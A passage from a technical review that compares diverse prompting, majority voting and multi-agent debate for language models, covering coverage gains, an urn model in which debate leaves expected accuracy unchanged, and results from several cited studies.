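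The two-prompt example contradicts this inequality as printed, even though it meets both conditions, with L_usual = 50% and L_mixed = 0. For eight samples, the inequality would put the mixture's failures below 0.9%, but the true figure is 0.8⁸ = 16.8% if each sample draws its prompt at random. The proof wrongly drops the questions that the usual prompt can never solve but another prompt can. Subtracting L_mixed instead of L_usual removes the contradiction. The broader conclusion that faithful variety raises coverage doesn't depend on this error.

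The conditions conflict, because prompts that differ more from the usual one are also more likely to make answers worse. If prompt B solved neither question, four samples from each prompt would cover 43.5%, less than the 49.2% from prompt A alone.

To test this trade-off, Wang and colleagues added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming questions, and drew 40 samples with each. The texts were baking tips, general advice on learning or problem-solving, ideas for solving the question, a rephrasing of the question, and an exact repetition of it. Coverage was highest with the ideas for solving the question, and lower with texts that were less relevant or closer to the question's own wording. Baking tips and exact repetition did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

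A further experiment suggests that relevant ideas raise coverage partly because they vary. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, coverage was noticeably lower when all the samples shared one idea than when they drew on 50 or 100 different ones. The quality of the hints in those ideas also matters, since ideas from a stronger model raised coverage further.

Another control put lines from "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, in the prompt. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, coverage at 100 samples was 82.1% with the plain prompt, 81.6% with the poem, 82.6% with roles and 89.9% with strategy instructions. So an arbitrary change to the prompt is not enough to raise coverage. But the poem produced hardly any variety, since the solutions resembled each other as much as those from the plain prompt did, so we can't tell from this control whether irrelevant variety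 would help.

### Results with 100 samples

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times. In the last column, the ideas came from a pool of four models that included GPT-4o-mini itself. The figures are coverage:

| Test | Plain prompt | Its own ideas | Ideas from GPT-3.5 | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
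| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The samples were also least alike in the last column. The gains over the plain prompt were 17 of 200 questions on MMLU-Pro, six of 100 on MATH and seven of 164 on HumanEval. The gains on MATH and HumanEval are small enough that luck could account for a good part of them.

The largest gain, on MMLU-Pro, is the hardest to interpret. The questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost always include the right answer, and coverage can rise simply because a model spreads its answers over more options. HumanEval gives better evidence because a program has to pass hidden tests, which it is very unlikely to do by luck.

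Wang and colleagues recommend the method mainly for weaker models, because the gains on HumanEval shrank as models grew. With ideas from a pool of models, coverage rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 96.3% to 98.2% for one with 72 billion. But the large model had far fewer unsolved problems to begin with, and the proportional reductions were closer. The small model's unsolved problems fell by 60%, from 15 to six, and the large model's by 50%, from six to three. When the models wrote their own ideas, only the small one improved.

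All these comparisons give each method 100 samples, but token use differs because writing the ideas takes extra tokens. In a separate test on HumanEval with up to 50 samples, Wang and colleagues plotted coverage against all output tokens, including those used to write the ideas. Sampling with injected ideas still solved more problems than plain sampling for the same number of output tokens, and writing 10 or 50 ideas per call worked better than writing one at a time. Strategy instructions also beat plain sampling while using about the same number of tokens per sample, and Wang and colleagues suggest trying such fixed prompts first. They did not count input tokens, which slightly favours the injected ideas.

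Wu and colleagues found similar gains on harder problems. They tested a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Coverage at 64 samples was 53.3% (48 of 90 problems) with plain sampling, 57.8% (52) with outlines from an untrained planner, and 62.2% (56) with outlines from a planner trained to maximise coverage. Averaged over five mathematics tests, 32 samples with the trained planner covered more problems than 64 plain samples (58.3% against 55.8%). This comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the planner.

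### One call that lists many answers

Ideas written in separate calls can overlap, because no call has the others' output in its context. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the variety in multi-agent systems' answers comes from having several instances or from giving each instance a different prompt.

The experiment used 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds. For each question, a model first listed two to 16 perspectives, such as ethical, psychological and political. It then wrote one answer per perspective in three ways: in parallel calls without access to each other's answers, in successive calls with access to the earlier ones, and as a list in a single call. Each procedure ran for four rounds, and every new round included all the answers from previous rounds.

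Cui and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers. It is 1 if all the answers have the same meaning, and equals the number of answers if they have nothing in common. For all three models tested, the single list was the most varied and the parallel calls were the least. The parallel calls became much more varied after the first round, once the models could see earlier answers. With 16 perspectives, the parallel calls cost 8.5 times as much as the list and the successive calls 12.1 times as much, with output tokens priced at four times input tokens.

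This complicates the claim that a model should never see other samples when it writes its own. A model that sees earlier answers can avoid repeating them if it is asked to write something different, whereas in a debate it is prompted to improve its answer in light of the others, which encourages agreement. In Wu and colleagues' method, the planner sees the previous outlines when it writes each new one, but the solutions are written independently.

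The experiment measured variety, not accuracy, because the questions had no single correct answer. A check found very few logical contradictions in either the lists or the parallel answers. A model might still write worse solutions to a hard mathematics problem if it had to write 16 full solutions in one response rather than in 16 separate calls.

### Why a vote can lose

Even when coverage is high, a user who needs one answer still needs a way to pick it from the samples. If a majority vote picks it, variety among the samples can make the chosen answer less likely to be correct.

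In the two-prompt example, prompt A gives the right answer to question 1 in 40% of samples. Suppose that both prompts also give the same wrong answer in 30% of samples, and that their remaining answers are scattered. With prompt A alone, a vote over many samples returns the right answer, 40% to 30%. With an equal mixture of the prompts, the right answer's share falls to 20% while the wrong answer's stays at 30%, so the vote returns the wrong answer. If the prompts swap roles on question 2, a vote over many samples gets one of the two questions right with prompt A and neither with the mixture, even though the mixture's coverage approaches 100%.

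If the errors were more scattered and no wrong answer had a share above 10%, the correct answer, with its 20% share in the mixture, would win the vote on both questions. Varied prompts would then beat prompt A under voting too.

Wang and colleagues state in a proposition that, with unlimited samples, voting succeeds only if the correct answer is the most probable one, while coverage requires only that the correct answer have a nonzero probability. When they tested voting on MATH, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over plain sampling.

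Wu and colleagues report a case where outlines raised coverage but lowered single-sample accuracy. An untrained planner with 4 billion parameters wrote the outlines for a solver of the same size. On the AIME, coverage at 64 samples (the score with a perfect checker) rose from 65.6% to 66.7%, but the accuracy of one sample taken at random fell from 37.2% to 31.6%.

Diverse sampling is most useful when an exact checker, such as a thorough set of unit tests, can recognise a correct answer. With a trained checker, the extra variety may also produce more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

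Wang and colleagues report that diverse samples still help when the model judges its own answers, but their criteria were lenient. On MATH, the model scored all its solutions, and a question counted as solved if any of the ten it scored highest was correct. On HumanEval, the model wrote ten unit tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed at least one. Neither criterion required the model to pick a single correct answer, so the results don't show that self-judgement can use the extra coverage to improve accuracy.

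### Varied prompts against debate

Very few experiments compare debate directly with varied prompts at an equal token budget. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included a debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared debates that used personas with votes that did not. It is also unfair to compare the coverage of 100 varied samples with the accuracy of a debate's final vote, because a checker, if one is available, could examine every response in the debate too.

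Tran and Kiela come closest to comparing debate with diverse sampling at equal tokens. They compared debate with a method that splits the same number of thinking tokens between four roles. Two instances solve the question, one extracts facts and one looks for pitfalls, and an aggregator then combines their work. Averaged over four models and two tests, the methods practically tied. Debate was ahead by 1.5 points at a cap of 500 tokens (38.0% to 36.5%), and the four-role method was ahead by 0.3 points at 10,000 (42.3% to 42.0%). This is only a partial test of diverse sampling, because two of the four roles do not answer the question and a model rather than a checker produces the final answer.

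Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared votes and debates with and without varied personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The instances came from three small models, and the debates lasted four rounds, so a debate between four instances took as many calls as a vote between 16. These are the average accuracies over seven tests, matched by calls in this way:

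| Method | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, same persona | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Vote, varied personas | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Debate, same persona | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| Debate, varied personas | 67.9% | 72.7% |

At 16 calls, the varied vote beat the varied debate by 5.6 points, even though the debating instances also had to read each other's answers. The gap at eight calls is less informative because a debate between only two instances can end in a tie. The averages for the varied vote are recalculated from the results on each test because the paper's averages are up to 2.8 points too high.

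The gain from personas seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that varied prompts don't reliably improve voting results. The mixture of models probably explains much of the difference. When all the instances ran the same model, varied personas raised the best voting score only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

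## Whether revision adds anything that a vote does not

Answers can become more accurate over the rounds of a debate or only more alike, and the falling entropy that Wang, Jain and colleagues measured is compatible with both. A vote over the first answers already captures any initial agreement, so revision justifies the extra tokens only if reading another instance's answer makes an instance more likely to be right.

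### Debate as drawing balls from an urn

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model of debate in which reading other answers produces agreement and nothing else. It works as follows:

1. Each instance has a belief, which consists of a positive number α_k for every possible answer k.
2. To respond, the instance draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1) and then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, it gives answer k with probability α_k / Σ_j α_j.
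3. In an exchange, the instance counts how many of the responses it reads give each answer, and adds these counts to its numbers.
4. It draws a new answer from the updated belief.

The numbers behave like coloured balls in an urn. Suppose an instance's urn holds three correct balls and two wrong ones, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads the answers of two peers, each right with probability 0.6, and adds one ball for each:

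| Peers who are right | Probability | Correct balls afterwards | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| 1 | 48% | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| 0 | 16% | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |

The peers contribute 1.2 correct balls on average, so the expected chance of a right answer is (3 + 1.2)/7 = 0.6, the same as before. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. The chance of a right answer may rise or fall during a single debate, but its average over many debates stays the same.

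The proof requires that the responses an instance reads be correct, on average, as often as its own. This condition holds when copies of one model all read each other's responses. It also holds when an instance reads only its own earlier answer, so self-revision doesn't raise expected accuracy in this theoretical model either. The condition can fail when the instances are different models, or when each instance reads only some of the others' responses.

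The theorem concerns the accuracy of a single instance, but a debate ends in a vote, and in the same urn model revision makes that vote less accurate. If three instances each start with three correct balls and two wrong ones, a vote over their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. Suppose each instance then adds all three answers, including its own, to its urn and answers again. Each is still right 60% of the time, but a vote over the new answers is right only 64.2% of the time, because the urns all received the same answers and the errors coincide more often. A vote over six independent answers, the same number of responses as in the debate, would be right 68.3% of the time.

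All of this follows from the assumption in step 3 that an instance adds a ball for a wrong answer with an obvious mistake as readily as for a right answer with a clear derivation. Supporters of debate reject that assumption. The theorem implies that debate can work only if the models give right answers more weight than wrong ones, but it doesn't establish whether debate works.

### Votes and debates on seven tests

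Choi and colleagues ran debates of five instances on seven tests and compared them with a vote over the five first answers. The debates had two, three or five exchanges. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | One answer | Vote, 5 responses | Debate, 15 responses | Debate, 20 responses | Debate, 30 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

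The vote came first while using at most a third as many responses as the debate. For Qwen, however, the debate's whole deficit came from the two mathematics tests. The 15-response debate scored 76.0% on arithmetic against 99.0% for the vote, and 88.7% on GSM8K against 94.0%. On the five multiple-choice tests, the debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven tests.

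To check the theorem, Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the five instances from round to round and found it nearly flat. On arithmetic, Qwen's average fell from 54.0% to 49.4% over the plot. But a single independent answer was right 81.4% of the time, so most of the drop seems to have happened in the first exchange, before the plot begins. A martingale would not produce a fall of 27 points. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per response, which could have cut off answers if instances wrote longer solutions after reading four others. On the multiple-choice tests, the first exchange changed Qwen's average by less than two points, which fits the theorem much better.

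Flat average accuracy across debate rounds is weak evidence that models revise by counting answers. Accuracy would also stay flat if the models weighed each other's reasoning but good and bad arguments persuaded them about equally often.

With stronger models, debate and voting scored about the same. Debate between three instances of GPT-4 scored within about a point of the vote on all four tests after one exchange, and Qwen2.5 32B scored 94.0% in debate and 94.3% by vote on GSM8K. On a summarising task, where no vote is possible, the quality scores of the best summary hardly changed from round to round, though the test used only 30 articles.

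The software that reads off the final answers can reverse the ranking. For their main results, Choi and colleagues told the instances to put the final answer in a fixed format. When they used the extraction rules of Du and colleagues instead, Qwen's GSM8K scores changed as follows:

| Way of extracting answers | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
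| Earlier rules | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

With the earlier rules, the software apparently missed many right answers, more in first responses than in revised ones. Debate can thus raise the measured score by tidying the format of the answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gains reported in earlier papers.

Two other versions of the debate used the majority answer as a guide to the right one. In one, an instance that agreed with the majority kept its answer, and in the other, every instance adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised Qwen's average after two exchanges from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote over five answers. When the software used the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as it appeared, the average rose to 82.9% after five exchanges. So instances would gain much more from recognising right answers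 than from following the majority more closely.

### Whether models count answers or judge reasoning

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested the counting assumption directly. They took 50 saved debates for each combination of a small model (Qwen3 4B or OLMo 3 7B) and a test (GPQA or MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU). In each debate, the first answers included both a right and a wrong one. They kept the question and an instance's own first answer fixed, changed only the text from its peers, and measured how far the log-odds of the right answer moved.

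On GPQA, a real response from a peer who was right had about the same effect as two short messages that merely supported the right answer, and on MMLU-Redux it had the effect of more than three. In the urn model, a real response and a short message would each add one ball. So a response with reasoning carries extra weight, although this alone doesn't show that good reasoning carries more weight than bad reasoning.

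Zhao and colleagues removed every stated answer and option letter from right and wrong solutions and matched the two in length, so a model that only counts answers would have nothing to count. The log-odds of the right answer were still higher after the right reasoning than after the wrong reasoning, by 4.6 and 5.5 for Qwen and by 2.0 and 2.1 for OLMo. Even a difference of 2.0 multiplies the odds by more than seven. This is the best evidence that step 3 of the urn model is wrong, at least for these models. Compared with neutral text, the wrong reasoning did little harm on average, and for Qwen it moved the odds slightly towards the right answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any reasoning about the question in the prompt.

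A model's probabilities can change without changing what it writes. When the models wrote fresh answers after three short messages supporting the right answer, average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. When the same messages left out the answer, accuracy was 31.5%. The improvement in written answers came from the stated answer, as expected if the models were counting answers. The experiment did not include three messages supporting a wrong answer, which might have lowered accuracy by as much.

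The urn model may also describe weaker language models better than stronger ones. In debates among four instances, Zhao and colleagues saw no gain over the first vote with the older Qwen2.5 3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3 4B.

### Revising without anyone else's answer

If a model instance improves after an exchange, the cause may be reading the other answers or simply trying again. *The Cost of Consensus* separates the two. Ten instances of a small model wrote three rounds of answers and then voted. In the debates, each instance read the other nine's answers, with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In a second condition, the instances received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In a third, they read reasoning about unrelated questions, to test the effect of extra text alone.

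The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects (MMLU-Hard). Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, and every other combination of model and question set used 100.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
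| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Revising alone beat debate in all six rows and used far fewer tokens. Unrelated reasoning beat the peers' reasoning in five of the six. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. The paper reports the other differences as significant, but its tests count three runs on the same questions as separate questions, which makes the results for 100 questions look more certain than they are.

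In the first column, Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% to 61.0% when ten instances revised their answers alone and then voted. At least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the questions, so even a perfect choice among them could not have exceeded that accuracy. In this experiment, revision clearly added something that a vote over the first answers could not.

The likely reason is that the first answers were rushed. The prompt limited the instances to four lines, and a single answer took about 200 tokens. One longer answer, written under a prompt to check carefully, scored 43.5% with 630 tokens. Ten such answers would use about 6,300 tokens, not much more than ten instances revising alone, but the experiment did not include a vote over them. On MMLU-Hard, one longer answer from Qwen scored 66.7%, the same as the ten revising instances, with a tenth of the tokens.

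Results from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, support this explanation. On GSM-Hard, a vote over ten first answers scored 73.0%, revising alone 73.6% and debate 72.0%. A model whose first attempt is thorough seems to gain little from a second. On MMLU-Hard, however, debate scored 90.0%, revising alone 87.0% and the vote 86.0%, a lead for debate of three or four questions out of 100.

The paper also counts how often instances changed their answers in debate. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen instances abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.9% of the time. For instances that are right 60% of the time, these rates nearly cancel out, because there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Per 100 answers, they would lose 7.7 right answers and gain 7.6, which is consistent with a martingale. Ministral did much worse on GSM-Hard, where it abandoned right answers 70.0%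 of the time and corrected only 10.7% of wrong ones. In the cases where revising alone succeeded and debate failed, more than half of Ministral's teams had started with a majority of right answers or close to it, with an average of 4.8 of the ten instances right in round 1.

The experiment's design put debate at a disadvantage. The software cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, so the model reading it often could not check it to the end, and it ordered the peers by confidence scores that were nearly useless. The paper cautions that it tested only one team size and one wording of the request to revise, that its main results cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that the unrelated reasoning may have carried over useful arithmetic. A check with Qwen2.5 32B on 100 GSM-Hard questions also favored revising alone, which scored 63.0% against 58.6% for debate. The advantage of revising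 alone also depends on temperature. At 0.7 instead of 0.4, Qwen scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard in debate and 60.0% alone.

When each Qwen instance read responses from two peers instead of nine, debate on GSM-Hard was about as accurate and used less than half as many tokens. It scored 59.7% with 8,251 tokens.

### Stated confidence and more varied first answers

In the urn example above, if right answers added a full ball and wrong answers only half a ball, the expected chance of a right answer would rise from 60% to 63.3% in one exchange. To get such weights, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that each instance state its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer, for the others to take into account. The researchers argue that expected belief in the right answer then rises each round if confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right.

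Untrained models barely meet that condition. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen's average stated confidence on GSM-Hard was 99.1 out of 100 when its answer was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, first to make the stated confidence more accurate and then to teach the instances to use each other's. During training, the models stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", so the discussion in these debates is partly a result of that reward.

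In their other change, the model writes ten first answers, and the software keeps five that include as many different final answers as possible. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of questions with a right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. The selection also weakens correct majorities. If seven of the ten are right and the other three give different wrong answers, the software keeps two right answers and the three wrong ones, so the right share falls from 70% to 40%. An instance that only counted answers would then do worse. The proof that varied answers help assumes that debates succeed more often when they start with more distinct answers, which is the point in dispute.

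Averaged over six tests, the two changes together beat a majority vote by 1.7 points with Qwen and 2.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B. The largest gain was on GPQA with Llama, from 29.0% to 35.2%, and the gains on MMLU were half a point or less. Variety without training scored more than two points below the vote on MMLU with both models. Removing the reward for accurate confidence from training also lowered the average score, so the confidence scores seem to matter.

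The vote used five responses, while the debate used 30, counting five first answers that the software discarded and 25 from five instances over five rounds. Huang and colleagues' vote on GSM8K gained 5.7 points simply by increasing from three responses to nine. The debating models had also trained on questions from four of the six tests. A fairer comparison would be a vote over 30 answers from the trained model, with each answer weighted by its stated confidence. This would use the new information without any exchange between instances.

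### Passing on only the disagreement

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, change which answers the instances read. Before each exchange, a filter model reads all the responses and picks the ones that disagree most with each other and with the current majority. The software passes these on word for word. If two instances answer A and one answers B, the two read only the argument for B. The third would get nothing new from the filter's choice, so it receives the full set. Every prompt also includes the result of the last vote and a score for the model's uncertainty about each answer, calculated from the answer's token probabilities.

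For an instance that merely counts, this would be harmful. With three instances that are each right 60% of the time, a minority of one is right in only 40% of two-to-one splits. Hearing more of the minority can help only if its arguments are more convincing when they are right. The method is thus an indirect test of whether models judge what they read. These are the averages over six tests:

| Model | Majority vote | Plain debate | Filtered debate |
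|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The filtered debate beat the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points. Most of the 5.9-point gain came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where the smallest model improved by 14.8 and 12.1 points. Choi and colleagues found that the method of extracting answers could reverse the ranking of vote and debate on GSM8K, so some of the gain on that test may be unrelated to disagreement. Adding only the last vote or only the uncertainty scores to the prompts gave lower averages than the filtered debate with all four models, which suggests that the filter itself helped.

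The comparison doesn't give debate and voting equal token budgets. Filtered debate uses fewer tokens than plain debate because it passes on fewer messages, but each instance still writes a new response in every exchange, and the filter has to read all the responses before passing any on. A vote with the same number of tokens would have more samples.

### Changing which answers are available

The closest of these comparisons to an equal budget is in *When Debate Helps*. Zhao and colleagues split a debate's gain over the first vote into three parts:

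gain = recovered + new − damaged

A question is recovered if a right answer was outvoted at first but became the debate's final answer. It is new if none of the first answers was right but the final one was, and damaged if the vote was right but the final answer was wrong. In one experiment with 300 MMLU-Redux questions, a vote among the four first answers was right on 72.3%, and at least one of the four was right on 84.0%, which left 11.7 points to recover. The debate's final answer was right on 76.3%, a net gain of 4.0 points over the vote.

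To increase the amount debate could recover, researchers made hundreds of slightly different versions of a model by adding small random changes to its weights, then selected four that could each answer questions the others missed. One selection method used agreement among the versions instead of an answer key. They prompted each instance to check its answer against its peers' answers and name the most important disagreement. There is little sign that this wording helped by itself. In the experiment with three supporting messages, accuracy was 65.5% with the verification prompt and 67.0% with a standard one.

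The rival was a vote over 20 samples. The debates had four instances and three exchanges, or 16 responses, so the vote had a small advantage in responses while the debates read far more input. Zhao and colleagues average over eight sets of questions, in which 60 accounting questions count as much as 739 from a mathematics competition. Counting all 1,685 questions equally gives these totals of right answers:

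| Method | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 samples | 1,325 (78.6%) | 1,184 (70.3%) |
| Plain debate | 1,358 (80.6%) | 1,192 (70.7%) |
| Debate between selected versions | 1,362 (80.8%) | 1,175 (69.7%) |

With Qwen, plain debate answered 33 more questions correctly than the vote, one of the better results for debate at a nearly equal number of responses. With OLMo, the two methods nearly tied. Selecting the versions barely changed the number of correct answers, but it beat plain debate by about one point on average across the eight datasets when the researchers repeated the debates five times with matched settings. Testing the Qwen versions for this selection took roughly 27 to 110 GPU hours per dataset.

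Part of debate's lead over the vote with Qwen comes from a questionable result on one of the eight sets. On its 60 moral questions, the vote scored 30% and plain debate 50%. But plain debate averaged 67.7% on the same questions in the five repeated runs, with very little variation, so the original 50% is probably wrong, and the vote's 30% may be too. Without this set, debate leads by 21 questions out of 1,625, or 1.3 percentage points.

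Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the final step, in which a judge model breaks ties. The judge raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the first answers, while the same procedure gave 78.5% after three exchanges. The exchanges therefore contributed two points, but they also added 12 responses to the original four, and the comparison does not include a vote over 16 responses.

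### An experiment that would separate correction from agreement

None of these studies completely isolates correction, but researchers could combine their methods. They would draw many answers to each question and keep only the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they would show one correct response from a peer to an instance that had answered wrongly, and one incorrect response to an instance that had answered correctly. If models only count answers, both instances should switch about equally often. If models correct errors, the instance that started with the wrong answer should switch more often. Easy questions could not produce this difference, because both instances answer the same question.

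Instances may abandon wrong answers more often than right ones even without a peer, so the researchers would also have each instance revise alone and subtract how often it switches. In other versions, the instance would see only the peer's final answer, or only the reasoning with the answer removed. In another, it would see right reasoning attached to a wrong final answer, which it would reject if it follows the reasoning and adopt if it copies. Using two or three peers on the wrong side would show how large a majority a good argument can overcome.

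This would show whether revision corrects answers. Testing whether debate uses tokens better than voting would also require a vote drawn from the same pool that uses as many tokens as the debate, compared once with input tokens counted and once without. The answers would need a fixed format and a token limit high enough for them to finish. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy requires about 2,000 questions. Most of the tests in this section used between 60 and 350.

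## Whether the second model should be a different one

A copy of a model tends to make the same mistakes as the original, so reading its answer may add little. A model that another company trained on other data may have knowledge the first one lacks, but it also makes mistakes of its own, and these can spread through the debate. Choi and colleagues' proof that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged does not cover teams of different models, so revision may be most likely to beat a vote when the models differ.

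### When another model's answer should help

Some pairs of models make the same errors much more often than others. Kim and colleagues found that errors coincide more often when two models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) drew five answers per question from each model on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and compared answers from two models at a time. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of cases for one pair of models and 2.1% for another.

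When two models make different errors, the one reading the other's answers can improve, but it can also get worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) derives a break-even point in *PACE*. If an exchange corrects a share f of wrong answers and makes a share s of right ones wrong, average accuracy falls whenever it starts above f/(f + s). With f = 20% and s = 10%, the break-even point is 66.7%. An instance that is right 60% of the time gains two percentage points from the exchange, and one that is right 80% of the time loses four.

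Both shares depend on the accuracy of the reference answer. Let p be the reader's accuracy and q the accuracy of the reference answer, and suppose their errors are independent. When the reader is wrong and the reference is right, the reader switches with probability α. When the reader is right and the reference is wrong, it switches with probability β. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)qα − p(1 − q)β

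This is positive only if

α/β > [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

| Reader's accuracy | Reference's accuracy | α must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 4β |
| 80% | 80% | β |
| 50% | 80% | β/4 |

A reader that switches indiscriminately (α = β) therefore gains accuracy from a stronger model, loses it from a weaker one and is unaffected on average by an equally accurate one. Shared errors make a weaker model even less useful. In the top row, both models are right on 40% of questions. If both were right on 45%, with each model's accuracy unchanged, α would have to be seven times β for the reader to break even.

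### What to compare a mixed team with

A debate between different models could beat a single answer because it uses more samples, uses more models, or lets the models read each other's answers. A vote with the same number of samples from the same models has the first two advantages, so if the debate beats the vote, the reading must be the reason. The other fair baseline is the strongest model alone with the whole token budget. If it beats the debate, the tokens used on the weaker models were wasted.

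Beating the average of the members' separate scores is much easier than beating the best member's score. If one model scores 80% and another 60%, a debate between them that scores 75% beats the average by five points, but the user would have done better to ask only the first model. A call to a small model may also cost a fraction of a call to a large one, so matching the number of calls may not match money or compute.

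Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats voting across different models as a legitimate baseline without communication, and adds a sensible rule for unequal budgets. A win for debate counts only if the baseline used at least as many resources, and a loss counts only if the baseline used no more. The paper's audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, including both teams of different models and teams of one model. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared or reversed when the system was compared with repeated sampling instead.

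When Wang and colleagues introduced mixture-of-agents, they reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the different proposers with repeated samples from the single best model and did better on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the proposers varied in quality. Voting across models can also add almost nothing. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best vote among three different models scored 89.61% and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

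### Heter-MAD

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025) reports the same experiments as the blog post *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*. Five same-model debate methods rarely beat a single chain of thought. Zhang, Cui and colleagues suspected that copies of one model added too little to each other's answers. Their remedy, Heter-MAD, can be used with any debate method. It picks a model at random for each response, and in their test it chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability.

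A team can therefore be less mixed than it sounds. With three instances, the first answers have a 25% chance of all coming from the same model. An instance can also switch models between rounds, so Llama might revise GPT-4o-mini's answer as if it were its own.

All five debate methods improved when they mixed two models, but Zhang and colleagues measured the gains against averages over the two. Their only baseline without debate was a single chain of thought, averaged the same way. They did not run a vote over answers from both models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the mixed version of AgentVerse, one of the five methods, scored below AgentVerse with GPT-4o-mini alone.

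Part of the improvement over a single chain could also come from sampling. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a plain vote beat a single chain on all seven tests where voting was possible, by 1.4 points on average. Their results suggest that mixing two models in a debate is better than picking one of the two at random and having it debate copies of itself, but they don't show whether the models needed to debate at all.

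### Eighty mixed teams against votes from the same models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* made the missing comparison between debate among different models and a vote over their independent answers. The researchers sorted 19 small open models into strong, medium and weak groups by individual accuracy, then built 80 teams of three, eight for each of the ten possible combinations of strengths. No team had two models from the same generation of one developer's models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the vote used nine independent answers, three from each member.

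Debate averaged 88.4% across arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and voting averaged 89.4%, a difference of −1.04 points (95% interval −1.61 to −0.52). Debate beat voting in 83 of 320 comparisons, each between a team's debate and the same team's vote. The difference was −0.93 points on a second set of questions, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular 100 questions used for each test. The two methods tied only on MMLU.

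The researchers also tried teams in which one model appeared twice:

| Team | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |
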